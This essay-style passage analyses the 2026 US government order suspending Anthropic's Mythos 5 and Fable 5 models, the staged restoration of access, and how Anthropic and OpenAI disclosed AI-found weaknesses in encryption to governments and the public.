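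The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor flaws that were already public. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. This is one of the sounder marginal-risk arguments, because the rival's model was already on the market. Anthropic added that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be fair, open and set out in law.

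Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order barred a New Zealand engineer at Anthropic's own offices but not an American criminal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A company that checked could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners.

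That might not be better for people abroad. Switching off the models for everyone treated Americans and foreigners alike, but it gave foreigners nothing and stopped American partners from using Mythos 5 to repair software used worldwide. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. A committee that counted everyone equally might reasonably have preferred to keep Mythos 5 running only for American defenders, if it could have verified their nationality in time.

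The government relaxed its order in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the government, in a letter dated June 26, let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the controls had been lifted, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

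| Date in 2026 | Mythos models, for chosen organisations | Fable models, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | None yet |
| June 2 | About 200 partners | None yet |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 for a small vetted group | Fable 5 released |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 off for everyone | Fable 5 off for everyone |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 cleared for a small group | Still off |
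| July 1 | Mythos 5 back for some US organisations | Fable 5 back worldwide |
| November | Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | Fable 5.2 on general release |

Sources disagree about what access foreign users regained. MeriTalk reports that global access returned for both models, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5 went back to "a set of US organizations". Anthropic is the better authority on its own customers. Its foreign partners seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two newer models and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to American organisations in September.

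Anthropic now invites security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, but hasn't made clear on its Mythos page whether foreign teams qualify. In June it promised to extend its reach abroad "much further". If foreign utilities still can't apply, their best option is Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model but with safeguards that limit the work they need.

### Weaknesses in the world's encryption

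Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether to share a discovery. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the result in any practical amount of time. A powerful enough quantum computer could, if anyone builds one. Governments and companies have therefore begun moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics.

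Anthropic had published this sort of research before. In July it described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one of which seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. It could publish safely because, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use.

In November it was more careful with some results on *lattices*, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. It showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published the papers on November 30. The main result was a faster attack that would need a quantum computer and work only on keys much larger than anyone uses. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a complaint that the weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms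 Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who didn't wait for the papers. A group of more than 20 cryptographers had already reviewed the work, and publication let anyone else check it.

The public can't check the other discoveries. In a joint statement dated December 5 and posted on OpenAI's website, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, and the companies say they aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

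Withholding the method is easy to defend because publishing it would help attackers at once, while defenders need years to replace old systems. But the companies also had to decide whom to warn, and a warning doesn't have to include the method.

### Who else was owed a warning

Others besides the US government knew before the public did. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of internet traffic, said that AI companies had briefed him. His advice, which Gongora reports in *Digital security*, was to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" is affected, which covers much of the encryption in use today. British officials had evidently also learned enough to judge the discovery, since Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause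 AI cryptography research*.

Officials in the European Union apparently lacked reliable information. Kurir's *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, which relays a Politico report in Serbian, describes governments that had to assess the risk and calm the public without it. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms and expected the key facts to arrive late. Britain was better informed than its neighbours, as it had been with Mythos in April. The joint statement names only the American government, so there is no public sign that anyone told officials in Kenya or Brazil.

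The public did get a general warning. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and gathers intelligence abroad, urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. German and British agencies gave similar advice within a day or so. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) cites Whitehouse's assurance that ordinary people are safe if they keep their apps updated and use reputable services. That is good advice in Britain, where he says about 70% of internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but it is less useful to someone in Malawi whose phone is too old to receive updates.

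For most people, a public warning may be enough, because the remedy is already known and nobody needs to understand the attack to install it. Timing matters more, because spies and criminals can copy encrypted data now and read it later, once they have the means. A hospital that moves its records to stronger encryption in 2030 can't protect copies stolen in 2026. The EU aims to protect its high-risk systems by the end of 2030, about three and a half years after OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish. An earlier warning might have brought the EU's date forward, but the companies won't say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much time was lost.

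Telling the NSA first also carries a risk for people abroad. The NSA found the flaw behind WannaCry and reportedly used it for more than five years to spy on foreign computers. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tools. There is no evidence that the agency is using the AI companies' findings in this way, and its public warning in December makes that harder. But an agency that both spies on foreign systems and protects systems at home has a reason to want the foreign ones to stay weak for a while, so telling it is no substitute for telling the people who depend on them.

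American officials have also been left out of an early warning. In 2017 Intel learned of serious flaws in its processors and told a few large customers, including the Chinese firm Lenovo. The US government's computer emergency team found out from the news in January 2018, and members of Congress were furious. They complained that Intel had chosen which countries heard first based on commercial ties. A European minister could now make much the same complaint about political ties.

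A fairer order would begin with the people who can repair software for everyone, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems. National cybersecurity agencies in all regions would come next, and they would learn which types of encryption are weak and how urgent the problem is, but not how the attack works. A public warning would follow. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and attackers who learn even the name of a weak system know where to look. These risks are a reason to keep the interval between the first warning and the public one short, perhaps a few weeks, but they don't justify leaving out whole continents.

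Some research findings may also be impossible to contain for long. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure that gives defenders time to respond, and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

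The events support her argument, since two rival companies found weaknesses separately within months. A pause could still delay others' discoveries a little if they rely on American models or results, and even a few months would help while hospitals and banks replace old systems. But a company that stopped looking would give up the chance to warn anyone. Her argument also implies, though she doesn't say so, that if attackers in any country may soon find the same weaknesses, a warning that reaches only Washington and London leaves defenders everywhere else behind the attackers.

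### How far a government can overrule a committee

A government can overrule a committee's decision about who may use a model. In the earlier hypothetical, limiting a security model gained $30 million at home and cost $90 million abroad, so the limit makes sense only to someone who counts a foreigner's dollar as less than a third of a compatriot's. A committee that counts everyone equally would open access, but a government that counts only its own citizens would forbid it, and the company would have to obey. On June 12, a government order took the decision away from Anthropic within a single evening, and neither its directors nor its trustees could have voted to ignore the order.

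The government's power over what a company discloses is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI describe "close consultation" with it on what to reveal and when, which could mean anything from advice to a veto. If officials only advised them, the companies share responsibility for who was told late. If officials forbade them to warn other governments, a committee could at most have objected and asked for the ban to end on a fixed date.

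The government has less control when it only makes a request. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued testing, and quoted Goldwasser in their defence. They also tightened security and added safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks. So a company can refuse a national security request from the American government, at least when no law compels it to comply. Neither company is known to have used that freedom to ask that anyone abroad be warned earlier.
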